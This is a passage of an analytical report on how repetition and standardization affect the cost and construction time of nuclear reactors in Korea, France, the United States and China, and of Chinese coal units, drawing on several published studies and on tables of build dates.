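Machines are the most dependable way to carry whatever know-how an engineer can build into them. A new shift in an existing factory is a good test, because new people take over equipment that others have already improved. The second shift's quick start in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied suggests that improved equipment carries know-how. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996) point out in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer* that whether it does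 so matters to managers planning additional facilities. A second factory would have to buy or reproduce the improved machines, and it would not have the colleagues from the earlier shift.

Engineers can use a reference site that is still operating to check what the documents omit. IBM made the same memory chip at Sindelfingen in Germany and Burlington in Vermont, and its engineers regularly compared the causes of lost yield at the two plants. They reported, in a passage quoted by Irwin and Klenow, that a breakthrough at one site spread very quickly to others and that yields rose at both. This is IBM's account of its own success, and there was no third plant without the comparisons to show how much they helped. The routine was practical, but it depended on both plants measuring yield losses in the same way. Intel's joint change control goes further by also keeping the processes the same.

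### What a gap between projects costs

In the plant example, a ninth plant started right after the eighth takes 25.8 months. The table shows how long the ninth plant takes if the owner waits before starting it, assuming that all the experience from the first eight is intact when the wait begins.

| Experience kept per year | No gap | 1-year gap | 3-year gap | 5-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (Thompson's lowest reading of the ships) | 25.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
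| 61 percent (Benkard's airliner) | 25.8 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| 3 percent (the 1990 estimate for the ships) | 25.8 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

The range is too wide for the table to serve as a forecast. The wartime yards were also busy for most of the period, and Lockheed slowed down rather than stopped for five years, so neither case shows directly what a long shutdown does. Among the housing series, the Finnish contractor who stopped after 39 houses needed noticeably more labor when he started again.

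A real plant owner would probably keep more know-how than the bottom row suggests. The drawings, safety review and test procedures survive a gap between projects, though some may need updating. Crews, supervisors and suppliers are more likely to be lost. A valve maker with no orders for three years may close its production line, and the owner then has to qualify a new supplier, as it would for a first plant.

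An owner can pay to keep some of this know-how. Suppose a plant costs 5 billion dollars, most of it already spent when a delay occurs, and the owner borrows at 7 percent. Each month of delay costs about 29 million dollars in interest. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, a three-year gap adds five months, or roughly 150 million dollars. Keeping a core team of 100 people for those three years at 200,000 dollars each per year would cost 60 million. This is worth paying if the team saves at least two of the five months and the next order comes. The ambulance study suggests that the team would also need real work during the gap, such as maintaining the existing plants or rehearsing difficult installations on a mock-up.

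## Korea's reactors, unit by unit

Korea comes close to having an owner who pays to keep a team together between projects. One utility group has ordered the country's reactors, nearly all in pairs, since the late 1970s, and mostly the same firms have designed and equipped them since the late 1980s. They started building twelve reactors of about 1,000 megawatts between 1989 and 2008, and have started seven of 1,400 megawatts since then.

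### From an American design to a Korean standard

Foreign vendors built Korea's first three reactors under turnkey contracts, handling everything from design to start-up. For the next six, as Ahn and Han recount, the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) managed construction with a foreign architect-engineer and gave Korean firms more of the work. When KEPCO planned the next two, Yonggwang 3 and 4, reactor vendors were short of orders, so the Korean government could insist that they also teach Korean firms to design and make the plant.

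KEPCO chose the System 80 reactor from the American company Combustion Engineering, three of which were operating at Palo Verde in Arizona. According to KEDO, the organization formed in the 1990s to build reactors of this type in North Korea, engineers scaled the design down from 1,300 megawatts to 1,000 and used the lower heat output to widen its safety margins. They made about 100 other modifications, so even the first Korean pair was not a copy.

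At Yonggwang, Korean engineers drew up the plans jointly with the American suppliers, who kept responsibility for the result. Sargent & Lundy, an American architect-engineering firm, did the initial plant design, and Korea Power Engineering did the final design. At Ulchin 3 and 4, the first pair built to the Korean standard design, Korean firms were responsible for the whole project and the foreign suppliers were mainly consultants.

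Engineers completed the standard design in April 1991, 16 months after crews poured the first concrete at Yonggwang 3. The design could include lessons from designing the Yonggwang reactors, but hardly any from building them and none from running them. Crews then started building Ulchin 3 twenty months before Yonggwang 3 entered service.

Yonggwang 5 and 6 and Ulchin 5 and 6 repeated the Ulchin design with gradual changes, such as digital control and protection systems. In 2005 the industry renamed the design OPR-1000, and four more units followed at Shin Kori and Shin Wolsong. The larger APR1400 draws on System 80+, Combustion Engineering's successor to System 80.

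Korea Power Engineering, now KEPCO E&C, has been the architect-engineer throughout. Korea Heavy Industries, now Doosan Enerbility, has supplied the main reactor equipment, and one KEPCO subsidiary has made the fuel. Ownership has changed only through a 2001 reorganization, in which KEPCO transferred its reactors to its subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP). The main construction contractor has varied more. According to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*, a consortium led by Hyundai built the first two APR1400s, while Samsung, Doosan and Hanwha won the contract for the third pair. Design offices and equipment factories were therefore more likely than site crews to retain know-how from one pair to the next.

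### What the dates show

The dates in the table come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Korea, Republic of*, which runs to the end of 2021. The completion date of Shin Hanul 1 comes from World Nuclear Association, and that of Shin Hanul 2 from World Nuclear News' *Fourth Korean APR-1400 begins commercial operation* (2024). Yonggwang is now called Hanbit, Ulchin is now Hanul, and Shin Kori 3 to 6 are now Saeul 1 to 4.

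| Unit | Design | First concrete | Commercial operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanbit 3 | Scaled System 80 | Dec 1989 | Mar 1995 | 63 |
| Hanbit 4 | Scaled System 80 | May 1990 | Jan 1996 | 67 |
| Hanul 3 | OPR-1000 | Jul 1993 | Aug 1998 | 61 |
| Hanul 4 | OPR-1000 | Nov 1993 | Dec 1999 | 74 |
| Hanbit 5 | OPR-1000 | Jun 1997 | May 2002 | 59 |
| Hanbit 6 | OPR-1000 | Nov 1997 | Dec 2002 | 61 |
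| Hanul 5 | OPR-1000 | Oct 1999 | Jul 2004 | 58 |
| Hanul 6 | OPR-1000 | Sep 2000 | Apr 2005 | 55 |
| Shin Kori 1 | OPR-1000 | Jun 2006 | Feb 2011 | 56 |
| Shin Kori 2 | OPR-1000 | Jun 2007 | Jul 2012 | 61 |
| Shin Wolsong 1 | OPR-1000 | Nov 2007 | Jul 2012 | 56 |
| Shin Wolsong 2 | OPR-1000 | Sep 2008 | Jul 2015 | 82 |
| Saeul 1 | APR1400 | Oct 2008 | Dec 2016 | 98 |
| Saeul 2 | APR1400 | Aug 2009 | Aug 2019 | 120 |
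| Shin Hanul 1 | APR1400 | Jul 2012 | Dec 2022 | 125 |
| Shin Hanul 2 | APR1400 | Jun 2013 | Apr 2024 | 130 |
| Saeul 3 | APR1400 | Apr 2017 | Testing in September 2026 | – |
| Saeul 4 | APR1400 | Sep 2018 | Not yet licensed in September 2026 | – |

The six smaller pairs took an average of 65, 67, 60, 56, 59 and 69 months to build. Construction time rose by 3 percent from the first pair to the second, fell by 11 and then 6 percent over the next two pairs, and rose by 5 and then 17 percent over the last two. The two completed APR1400 pairs averaged 109 and 127 months.

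In seven of the eight completed pairs, the second reactor took longer than the first, though the crews may still have learned from the first. In each of the first three pairs, they poured the second foundation three to five months after the first, but the second reactor entered service seven to seventeen months after its twin. Crews and test teams presumably moved from one reactor to the other, so the second spent part of its construction time waiting for them. Hanul 4 had also been supplying the grid for a year before its owner declared it commercial. Hanul 6, the only second unit that took less time than its twin, was started a full year after it.

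The first unit of each pair gives a cleaner comparison. The first units of the six smaller pairs took 63, 61, 59, 58, 56 and 56 months to build. Fitting Wright's formula to these times gives a learning rate of about 3 percent. Fitting it to all twelve smaller reactors gives about 1 percent, with so much scatter that the true rate could be zero. Leaving out Shin Wolsong 2 raises that estimate to about 4 percent.

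The builders learned to save at most about seven months, or 11 percent, over six pairs. Some of that saving may have come from better tools and suppliers rather than from repetition, since the pairs span 18 years and an improvement of 0.6 percent a year would produce the same saving. But the design also kept changing, and the builders may have needed part of what they learned to keep those changes from adding time.

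Korea's imported reactors suggest that most of the gain comes early. Kori 3 and 4, from the American company Westinghouse, took an average of 72 months to build. Yonggwang 1 and 2, similar Westinghouse units with the same architect-engineer, averaged 64. KEPCO then bought two French reactors for Ulchin, and the average rose to 71. Three pairs are a small sample, and the sites differed, but the second Westinghouse pair saved about as much time as the whole later series of smaller Korean reactors.

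No reactor was under construction in Korea between April 2005 and June 2006, and by the end of that gap nobody had poured a new reactor foundation for nearly six years. Shin Kori 1 still took slightly less time to build than Hanul 5, the first unit of the previous pair. This is weak evidence that builders had not forgotten skills during the gap, because at a learning rate of 3 percent, losing half of all accumulated experience would add only about two months.

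Published claims of faster learning don't match these dates. An article in the trade publication NS Energy reported that construction time fell from 64 months at Yonggwang 3 to 55 at Ulchin 5, but its count of finished reactors implies that Ulchin 5 was still under construction. That reactor ended up taking 58 months. A Korean cost comparison published by the OECD's nuclear agency in 2000 shows a fall from 75 to 53 months, which doesn't match any pair in the IAEA's table. The comparison may use planned schedules or different start and end points.

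### The dispute over Korean costs

The best-known evidence on Korean costs is a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, they collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. Of the seven, Korea was the only one where costs fell continuously. Breakthrough, where two of the three worked, points out that Korea skipped the early demonstration plants, began with large imported reactors and had a single utility in charge.

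Critics objected that the Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear industry and that no outsider could audit them. This is a serious objection, because a state-controlled utility that hopes to sell reactors abroad has a reason to report low costs. Breakthrough put the data and a guide to them online, so others can check the calculations but not the underlying accounts.

Researchers still depend on the owner, KHNP, for detailed Korean records. Kwak and Lee's *Comparison of APR1400(Shin-Hanul 1,2) and AP1000(Vogtle 3,4) construction* (2024) takes its American data from reports published by the utility and the regulator. KHNP's construction department supplied the Korean data because the equivalent reports are not public.

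The IAEA's dates are easier to trust than the costs, because a reactor's connection to the grid is a public event. The dates support a modest fall in cost up to Shin Kori 1, since a shorter job needs less supervision and site rental, but they don't show how large the fall was. The paper came out before any APR1400 had entered commercial operation, so the falling cost trend it reports covers only the earlier reactors.

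Overnight cost excludes the interest that built up during the later delays. In 2017 the estimated cost of Saeul 3 and 4 was 8.63 trillion won, or about 4.3 trillion per reactor. If an owner has borrowed at 5 percent and spent nearly all of that 4.3 trillion, each further year of delay adds more than 200 billion won in interest per reactor.

### Delays from changing the design

KHNP planned to build the first APR1400 in 51 months, less time than any of the smaller reactors had taken, but it took 98. According to the World Nuclear Association, crews had to replace cables, which took until November 2014 and delayed completion by more than a year. Faulty valve parts then helped delay the first chain reaction until December 2015. Subtracting the year of cable work and the 13 months that followed leaves about 73 months, 17 more than Shin Kori 1 took.

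Much of that difference probably comes from switching to a new and larger design. The owner could have avoided it by building more OPR-1000s, but it would have needed seven of them to match the output of five APR1400s. The second pair of a new design should normally recover some of the lost time.

Rough comparisons suggest that physical work on the second pair, Shin Hanul 1 and 2, went at least as fast as on the first. At the end of 2018 the two reactors were 98 percent complete, 78 and 66 months respectively after their first concrete. Saeul 1, in the first pair, had needed 73 months to reach the end of its cable replacement.

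Kwak and Lee found that crews at Shin Hanul 1 finished most of the structural work within three years, compared with almost eight and a half at Vogtle 3, an American AP1000. Installing mechanical, electrical and plumbing equipment at Shin Hanul then took more than three more years. Crews should get better at this work with practice, but while the owner repeated the buildings, Shin Hanul 1 and 2 were the first reactors to use Korean-made coolant pumps and a new digital control system.

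The third pair's buildings changed as well. Power Magazine's *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026) reports that the reactor building's walls are 15 centimeters thicker, at 137 centimeters, and the auxiliary building's are 30 centimeters thicker, at 180. The pair also has an extra backup generator and about three times the storage for spent fuel, and engineers strengthened its earthquake protection after a 2016 earthquake near Gyeongju. Each change may have had good safety reasons, but the changes left crews with less work to repeat from Shin Hanul.

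Repetition should help operators avoid mistakes during testing. In August 2026 Saeul 3 shut down automatically because an operator had entered the wrong setting for the turbine's control valves. According to Segye Ilbo's *새울 3호기 자동 정지 원인은 ‘운전원 입력 오류’…원안위, 재가동 승인*, KHNP agreed to add a second check to its procedures and to train operators at all its plants on the case. Saeul 4 should benefit from these changes within months.

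### Delays that repetition could not prevent

The cable problem arose from fraud. In 2013 investigators found that safety cables in several Korean reactors had falsified test certificates, and the owner had to replace the cables. More practice at building reactors would not have exposed the false certificates. Standardization probably spread the damage, much as a flaw in an Intel recipe could reach every matched factory. The replacements affected Shin Wolsong 1 and 2 and Saeul 1 and 2.

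The fraud also distorts the comparison between Shin Wolsong's twin units. Unit 1 was already in commercial operation when it shut down for new cables, so its 56 months don't include the repair. Unit 2's 82 months include it because the unit was still unfinished. But the World Nuclear Association attributes a delay of only several months to the cables, so the rest of the 26-month difference must have other causes.

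Licensing delayed the APR1400s more than the cables did. After hydrogen exploded at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, regulators looked more closely at how hydrogen would be controlled in a reactor accident. At Shin Hanul 1, the safety review stalled over devices that remove hydrogen without electricity. KHNP had planned to load fuel in June 2019 but could not begin until July 2021.

Kwak and Lee partly attribute the delay to the policy of President Moon Jae-in, who took office in 2017 and wanted to phase out nuclear power. Nobody can cleanly separate the technical doubts from the politics, because the regulator was assessing the devices while the government was turning against new reactors. Shin Hanul 1 and 2 entered service 47 and 63 months, respectively, after they were 98 percent complete. Learning to build faster would hardly have shortened those waits, although settling the hydrogen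 question for the first reactor should have made the second one's review easier.

The most visible political intervention caused a much shorter delay. In July 2017 KHNP stopped work on Saeul 3 and 4, which were then 28.8 percent complete, while a jury of 471 randomly chosen citizens considered whether to continue. They voted to finish the reactors, and work resumed that November. The stoppage accounts for about four of the 113 months between first concrete and September 2026. Power Magazine also mentions a 52-hour limit on the working week from 2018 and a licensing review that lasted more than five years. Construction continued during the review, so its length can't simply be added to the other delays.

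The regulator finally licensed Saeul 3 in December 2025, and the reactor started its first chain reaction in April 2026. KHNP was aiming for commercial operation in October. On September 6, two days after the regulator approved a restart after the August shutdown, operators stopped the reactor again because steam was leaking from a pipe in the turbine building (OhmyNews, *새울 3호기 가동 중지, 신뢰성 무너져... 승인 중단해야*). Local campaigners called for a halt to the reactor's approval. The licensing decision on Saeul 4 is due in December.

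The political uncertainty lasted longer for the next pair, Shin Hanul 3 and 4. KHNP suspended design work on them in 2017 and did not pour the first concrete until May 2025, more than six years after it had started Saeul 4. It expects to complete Shin Hanul 3, Korea's seventh APR1400, by 2032. That allows nearly seven years for construction, compared with the 51 months KHNP planned for the first APR1400.

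## What reactor fleets in France, the United States and China show

Korea has built too few reactors of each design to give a reliable learning rate. France and the United States have together built about 150, so researchers can examine more precisely whose experience and which designs make the next reactor cheaper. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) does this using overnight costs for reactors built between 1966 and 2002.

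EDF was the architect-engineer for all 58 French reactors and used six models, while American utilities hired many architect-engineers and built about 100 reactors of 14 models. In 2010 euros, the cost of French reactors rose from €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000. The cost of American reactors rose from €600 per kilowatt in 1972 to €8,500 in 1989, and two completed in 1986 cost €2,000 and €6,250 per kilowatt.

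### Separating cost from construction time

A utility can pay for overtime to finish a reactor sooner, which raises the cost. Delay also raises the cost, because crews and equipment stand idle. Simply comparing cost with construction time would mix these two effects, so Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated two linked equations. In simplified form:

ln(cost) = a × ln(construction time) + effects of experience, diversity and other factors

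ln(construction time) = d × ln(expected demand) + effects of experience, diversity and other factors

Expected demand for electricity appears only in the second equation. A utility that expects demand to grow quickly wants its reactor sooner, but that expectation shouldn't directly change the cost of the work. The assumption is debatable, because a boom also raises wages and leaves suppliers with more orders. The equations partly allow for this by including the prices of labor and cement and the number of reactors under construction.

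On these estimates, a reactor that takes 10 percent longer to build costs about 20 percent more. The figure drops to 11 percent, and is only weakly significant, when the model also accounts for nuclear patents. Construction time clearly matters for cost, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured experience by sorting the reactors already completed in the same country into four groups. Their sample has 128 observations, because French costs are available only for pairs of reactors. In the table, a negative coefficient means that experience lowers cost or shortens construction, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

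| Experience with | Effect on cost | Effect on construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Same architect-engineer, same model | −0.142* | 0.009 |
| Same architect-engineer, other models | 0.025 | 0.026* |
| Other architect-engineers, same model | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Other architect-engineers, other models | −0.068 | 0.141* |

Costs fell only with a firm's experience of building the same model. When Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel counted all of a firm's reactors, or all reactors of a model regardless of who had built them, the effect was no longer significant. An owner who buys a design that others have built many times may therefore save little if a new architect-engineer runs the project. The evidence for this distinction comes entirely from the United States, because France had only one architect-engineer.

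These coefficients come from the working paper. The abstract of the published journal article (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2015) gives the same main conclusions.

### How much the second reactor saves

Experience could also lower costs by shortening construction, so the total effect combines both equations:

−0.142 + 1.933 × 0.009 ≈ −0.124

The figure 1.933 is the effect of construction time on cost. The result means that 1 percent more experience lowers cost by 0.124 percent. The working paper concludes that the second reactor of a model costs 12.4 percent less than the first, but this multiplies the 0.124 percent saving by 100, as if each additional 1 percent of experience saved the same amount. Slides that Escobar Rangel and Berthélemy (2014) presented under the same title show that the equations use logarithms of experience, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.124), or about 8 percent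 per doubling.

The saving on the second reactor also depends on the choice of curve. As a check, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel replaced the logarithm with 1/(1 + X), where X is the number of reactors the firm has completed. On this curve, the second reactor costs 14 percent less than the first, and repetition never saves more than 26 percent. If the power law starts from the first reactor, both curves give a saving of 24 percent after eight completed reactors. After 64, the power law gives about 40 percent and the other curve gives 26 percent. No firm in the data had completed more than 14 reactors of one model, so the data can't show which curve is right for a long series.

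Some of this saving may come from reusing the first reactor's design rather than from learning, and the equations don't separate the two effects.

A fixed design cost would also help to explain why the same experience had no significant effect on construction time. The estimate of 0.009 is precise enough to make a time saving of more than about 1 percent per doubling of experience unlikely. In Korea, too, most of the cost saving came from design and management services.

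Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel defined a model by its manufacturer, cooling system and containment. Under this loose definition, 21 American reactors are the same Westinghouse model, although few were true copies. True copies might have saved more money or time, so the definition may hide some of the benefit of repetition.

### The effect of building several models at once

The number of different models under construction did affect construction time. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured this with an index, calculated for the moment when work on each reactor began:

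H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one model's share of the reactors under construction in the country. H is 1 if all the reactors are the same model and 0.25 if four models have equal shares. A one-point increase in H lowers the logarithm of construction time by 0.566, so going from four equally common models to two would shorten construction by about 13 percent.

H averaged 0.47 in France and 0.15 in the United States. This difference would make construction about 17 percent shorter in France, which is roughly half of the actual gap between the countries. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that when fewer models are being built, regulators can review them faster and suppliers are less likely to run into bottlenecks. A utility can therefore benefit even on its first reactor of a model if others are building the same one.

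Shorter construction should also lower costs, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the main version, the direct effect of H on cost is positive but not significant. In a check that gives each country its own time trend, the effect becomes significant at 1.249 and outweighs the 0.908 saving from shorter construction, so a more uniform program would cost more overall. The working paper reports that the checks left its results unchanged. That is true for construction time but not for cost, so low diversity isn't a reliable way to reduce costs.

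Construction took about 2 percent longer with each doubling of a firm's own experience with other models, and about 10 percent longer with each doubling of other firms' experience with them. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel conclude that know-how doesn't transfer directly between models. But a lack of transfer hardly explains why experience would lengthen construction. Other firms' experience with other models is close to a count of every reactor the country has built, so it rises as reactors become more complex and rules get stricter. The equations include a time trend and the effects of major accidents, but these may not fully account for those changes.

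Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel then studied construction times alone for 286 reactors in six countries. They measured from the start of construction to grid connection.

| Country | Average years to build | Average H |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| South Korea | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| France | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The national averages show no clear link between uniformity and speed. Britain had the most uniform program but was nearly the slowest, and Japan was the fastest with a mixed one. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, however, reactors took less time to build when fewer models were under construction. Going from four equally common models to two would cut construction time by 7 to 11 percent, depending on how the equation treats time. As before, a firm's experience with the same model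 had no significant effect.

### Who managed the American projects

American reactors cost about 23 percent less when the utility acted as its own architect-engineer, as EDF did in France. This is the simplest explanation for some of the difference between the French and American fleets, although utilities able to do this work may also have been better run.

*Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2013) lists five earlier American studies of learning. Komanoff found a saving of 7 percent per doubling of experience, and Zimmerman found about 12 percent from the first unit of experience and 4 percent from the second. Cantor and Hewlett found 42 and 18 percent, but only where utilities managed their own plants. McCabe found 9 percent for each unit a builder added, and Cooper found that costs rose with experience. These studies used much the same American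 fleet, so the wide range shows how strongly the estimate depends on which other factors an analyst includes.

Most of the increase in American costs had other causes, including changing safety rules and falling productivity on site. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lengthened construction in the United States by about 31 percent and had no significant effect in France. Changes of that size can easily hide an 8 percent saving per doubling.

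### The French cost dispute

*An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that reactor costs in France rose as more reactors were built. France had stable rules, one owner and long series of similar reactors, so repetition should have been most likely to lower costs there. Grubler's article based on the report describes the French program as a case of "negative learning by doing".

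He had to infer the costs, because the government had published only the program's total spending each year. He divided each year's spending among the reactors then under construction, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls. In 1998 francs, the cost per kilowatt rose about 3.5-fold, from about 4,200 in the mid-1970s to 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last reactors. Different assumptions gave increases of 3-fold to 4.2-fold.

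The last figure is the least reliable. Few reactors were under construction after 1990, so Grubler averaged the remaining years. Any spending wrongly included in those years, or assigned to the wrong reactor, would greatly change the cost per kilowatt. The increase of about 2.4 times up to 1990 is more reliable.

His construction times need no such inference. They run from the start of work to grid connection.

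| Series | Megawatts | Reactors | Average months | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 | Westinghouse license |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 | As CP0 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 | As CP1 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 | Larger Westinghouse license |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 | P4 with more French technology |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 | New French design |

EDF took standardization seriously during the first series. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the utility, recalled that when an engineer had a good idea, management filed it for the next series and said, "right now, we change nothing". Yet construction of the 34 reactors of 900 megawatts did not get faster, and the average construction time rose by four months from the first series to the third. EDF was building many of them at once, so later crews could often use only part of the experience from earlier reactors.

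Grubler blames the larger increases on the move to 1,300 megawatts, the changes that made the design more French, and above all the N4, which was too different for earlier experience to help much. He regards safety improvements as a minor cause. Planners had expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430, and some of the extra time came from EDF's decision to stretch out the remaining work after 1981 to keep skilled staff and factories busy. We can infer little from that part of the delay about whether the crews had learned.

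In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office, published construction costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these costs to test Grubler's result. The audited costs rose by 3.7 percent a year, compared with 9 percent in Grubler's estimates. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell with experience of building reactors of the same size and type, but not with total experience.

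These two findings are compatible. Suppose a utility builds four reactors of one model, and the cost per reactor falls by 8 percent with each doubling of the number built, from 100 for the first to 85 for the fourth. It then builds four of a second model, whose cost falls from 130 to 110, and four of a third, whose cost falls from 169 to 143. Costs fall within every model but rise across the twelve reactors as a whole, so an analyst who plots cost against total experience will find negative learning.

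Grubler's estimate of the increase was therefore too high, but the French evidence for learning within models is thin. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque had data on only 28 pairs of reactors. Reactor size, construction time and total experience had risen together, so an ordinary regression gave no significant results. They then used principal components to combine their variables into a few blended ones. One blend represented size, construction time and total experience, and another represented experience with similar reactors and operating safety. Because they related costs to these blends, it is hard to tell how much of the fall in costs came from experience alone. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) nevertheless concluded in the published version that standardization had led to significant cost reductions.

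The joint study with American reactors supports them, but it isn't independent, because it uses the same French costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that larger French reactors cost more per megawatt, but the joint study found that a reactor 10 percent larger costs about 5 percent less per megawatt, even after allowing for its longer construction. In France, size only changed when the design did, so French data alone can't separate the effects of size and design. American reactors of different sizes were under construction at the same time, which makes the joint estimate more credible on size.

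Both sides agree that French costs rose whenever EDF changed to a larger model. Grubler thinks such changes are hard to avoid with a technology this complex, because engineers, suppliers and research agencies all want the next design. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque treat them as a choice a utility could refuse. Boiteux's rule shows that a determined owner can refuse them for a while, but EDF abandoned it well before the program ended.

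### How China kept costs down

Most reactors built since 2005 are outside France and the United States. The usual studies of these two countries cover only 26 percent of the reactors built worldwide from 1960 to 2010, according to the Breakthrough Institute. *Better late than never, but never late is better*, by Portugal-Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, compares 380 reactors around the world and finds that newer ones cost 60 percent more on average than early ones. It also finds that the trend differs by country. Because the reactors are of many designs, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of repetition.

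China is the most important exception. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that China's overnight costs per watt had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Between 2005 and 2010 China ramped up construction, building about 30 reactors of two domestic models, the CNP and the CPR. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it moved to newer designs with more safety equipment. Keeping costs level through that change was a good result, since French costs rose whenever the design changed.

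The Chinese data are less reliable than the French audit. In the Harvard seminar *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu explained that he collected total investment figures from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that owners must submit. He tried to use final costs, which can differ greatly from estimates. The Taishan plant, for example, cost 70 percent more than first estimated. He then removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5 percent, typical for China's state-owned nuclear companies, and assigned the same cost to both reactors in a pair.

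Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in costs mainly to domestic supply. Some Chinese parts, such as tubes, cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Among operating plants, costs were lower where Chinese firms had a larger share of the contracts.

This comparison has only one explanatory variable, so it can't separate the effect of domestic supply from that of standardization. Most of the plants with the most Chinese equipment were also later copies of the CNP and CPR designs. Repeat orders give a Chinese pump maker a reason to invest in a production line that might not exist without the repeated design, and the saving from the cheaper pump is then counted as an effect of domestic supply. But China could have saved money by replacing imports even if every plant had been different, because its wages and prices were lower.

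The CPR, which Liu describes as the more standardized of the two models, is the best candidate for an effect of repetition alone. Its costs fell with experience, but over the same period its share of Chinese equipment rose, and owners went from building two reactors on a site to four and then six. For the CNP, Liu found no significant learning, and domestic supply explained the changes in cost well.

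The effect of state finance is easier to separate, at least in part. Cheap loans can't directly explain the fall, because Liu and colleagues compare overnight costs, which exclude interest. If an owner spends evenly over five and a half years, interest adds about 10 percent to the overnight cost at a rate of 3.5 percent and about 21 percent at 7 percent, so the lower rate makes the completed plant about 9 percent cheaper. State backing may have saved more indirectly, because steady orders and guaranteed electricity prices made it safe for suppliers to expand.

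### Chinese construction times

Liu also examined whether experience shortened construction, dividing each project into structural work, equipment installation and testing. Construction firms got faster at structural work with experience, while installation firms got slower. He attributes the slowdown to equipment that differed between models and became more complicated. Total construction time may therefore hardly change because faster work at one stage offsets slower work at another.

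Total construction time for Chinese reactors was stable, except that the first reactors of new designs took longer. The second reactor of a pair took about as long as the first. Liu suggests that owners hurry to finish the first because it brings in revenue and publicity. He concludes that learning has had little effect on Chinese reactors, which is somewhat stronger than his results on structural work support.

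The Hualong One, China's own third-generation reactor, is the obvious design to check for that early gain. Two state companies, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear (CGN), began with somewhat different versions. The table uses the dates the owners announced.

| Unit | Company | First concrete | Commercial operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuqing 5 | CNNC | May 2015 | Jan 2021 | 69 |
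| Fuqing 6 | CNNC | Dec 2015 | Mar 2022 | 75 |
| Fangchenggang 3 | CGN | Dec 2015 | Mar 2023 | 87 |
| Fangchenggang 4 | CGN | Dec 2016 | May 2024 | 89 |
| Zhangzhou 1 | CNNC | Oct 2019 | Jan 2025 | 63 |

Neither company built its second Hualong One faster than its first. CNNC's third, Zhangzhou 1, was at a new site and took six months less than Fuqing 5 and a year less than Fuqing 6. Work on it began 15 months before Fuqing 5 entered service, so crews could use the lessons from Fuqing 5's structural work but had to wait for most of those from testing. The pandemic overlapped with work on all five reactors and may have delayed some more than others. Zhangzhou 1 took about as long as most Chinese reactors, which is five to six years according to Liu and colleagues. CNNC seems to have recovered the time it lost when it changed to a new design, but one reactor is too little evidence that it can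 build the Hualong One faster than its older models.

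## China's standard supercritical coal units

China has built coal units in far longer series than reactors, and in only a few sizes. It had 22 thermal units of at least 600 megawatts in 2000 and 609 in 2015, an increase of almost five doublings (Rawski, 2017, *Growth, Upgrading and Excess Cost in China's Electric Power Sector*). Nearly all of these units burn coal.

Many of China's standard coal units are supercritical. Their water is under so much pressure that it turns to steam without boiling, and the hotter, denser steam yields more electricity per ton of coal. Ultra-supercritical units raise the steam temperature further, to about 600°C. *Developments in China's coal-fired power sector* (Minchener, 2010) gives coal use as 299 grams per kilowatt-hour for a typical 600-megawatt supercritical unit and 286 for a 1,000-megawatt ultra-supercritical one.

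### How China settled on a few sizes

Chinese manufacturers used to make small units to their own designs. The government's planning commission wanted Chinese factories to make large, efficient ones, so foreign suppliers had to license their designs or form joint ventures to get much of the market. Most of the technology went to three groups, Harbin, Dongfang and Shanghai Electric, which each learned from different partners. Minchener believes the three had over 70 percent of domestic sales between them.

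| Group | Boiler partner | Turbine partner | Boiler layout | Coal mills at a reference plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin | Mitsubishi | Toshiba | Two shafts, gas rises then descends | Vertical |
| Dongfang | Hitachi | Hitachi | Two shafts, gas rises then descends | Ball mills |
| Shanghai | Alstom | Siemens | Single tower | Vertical |

By May 2008 power companies had 144 ultra-supercritical boilers on order. Of these, 84 were for 1,000 MW units, 46 for 660 MW units and 14 for 600 MW units. Minchener describes the 1,000 MW unit as a standard module in Chinese policy.

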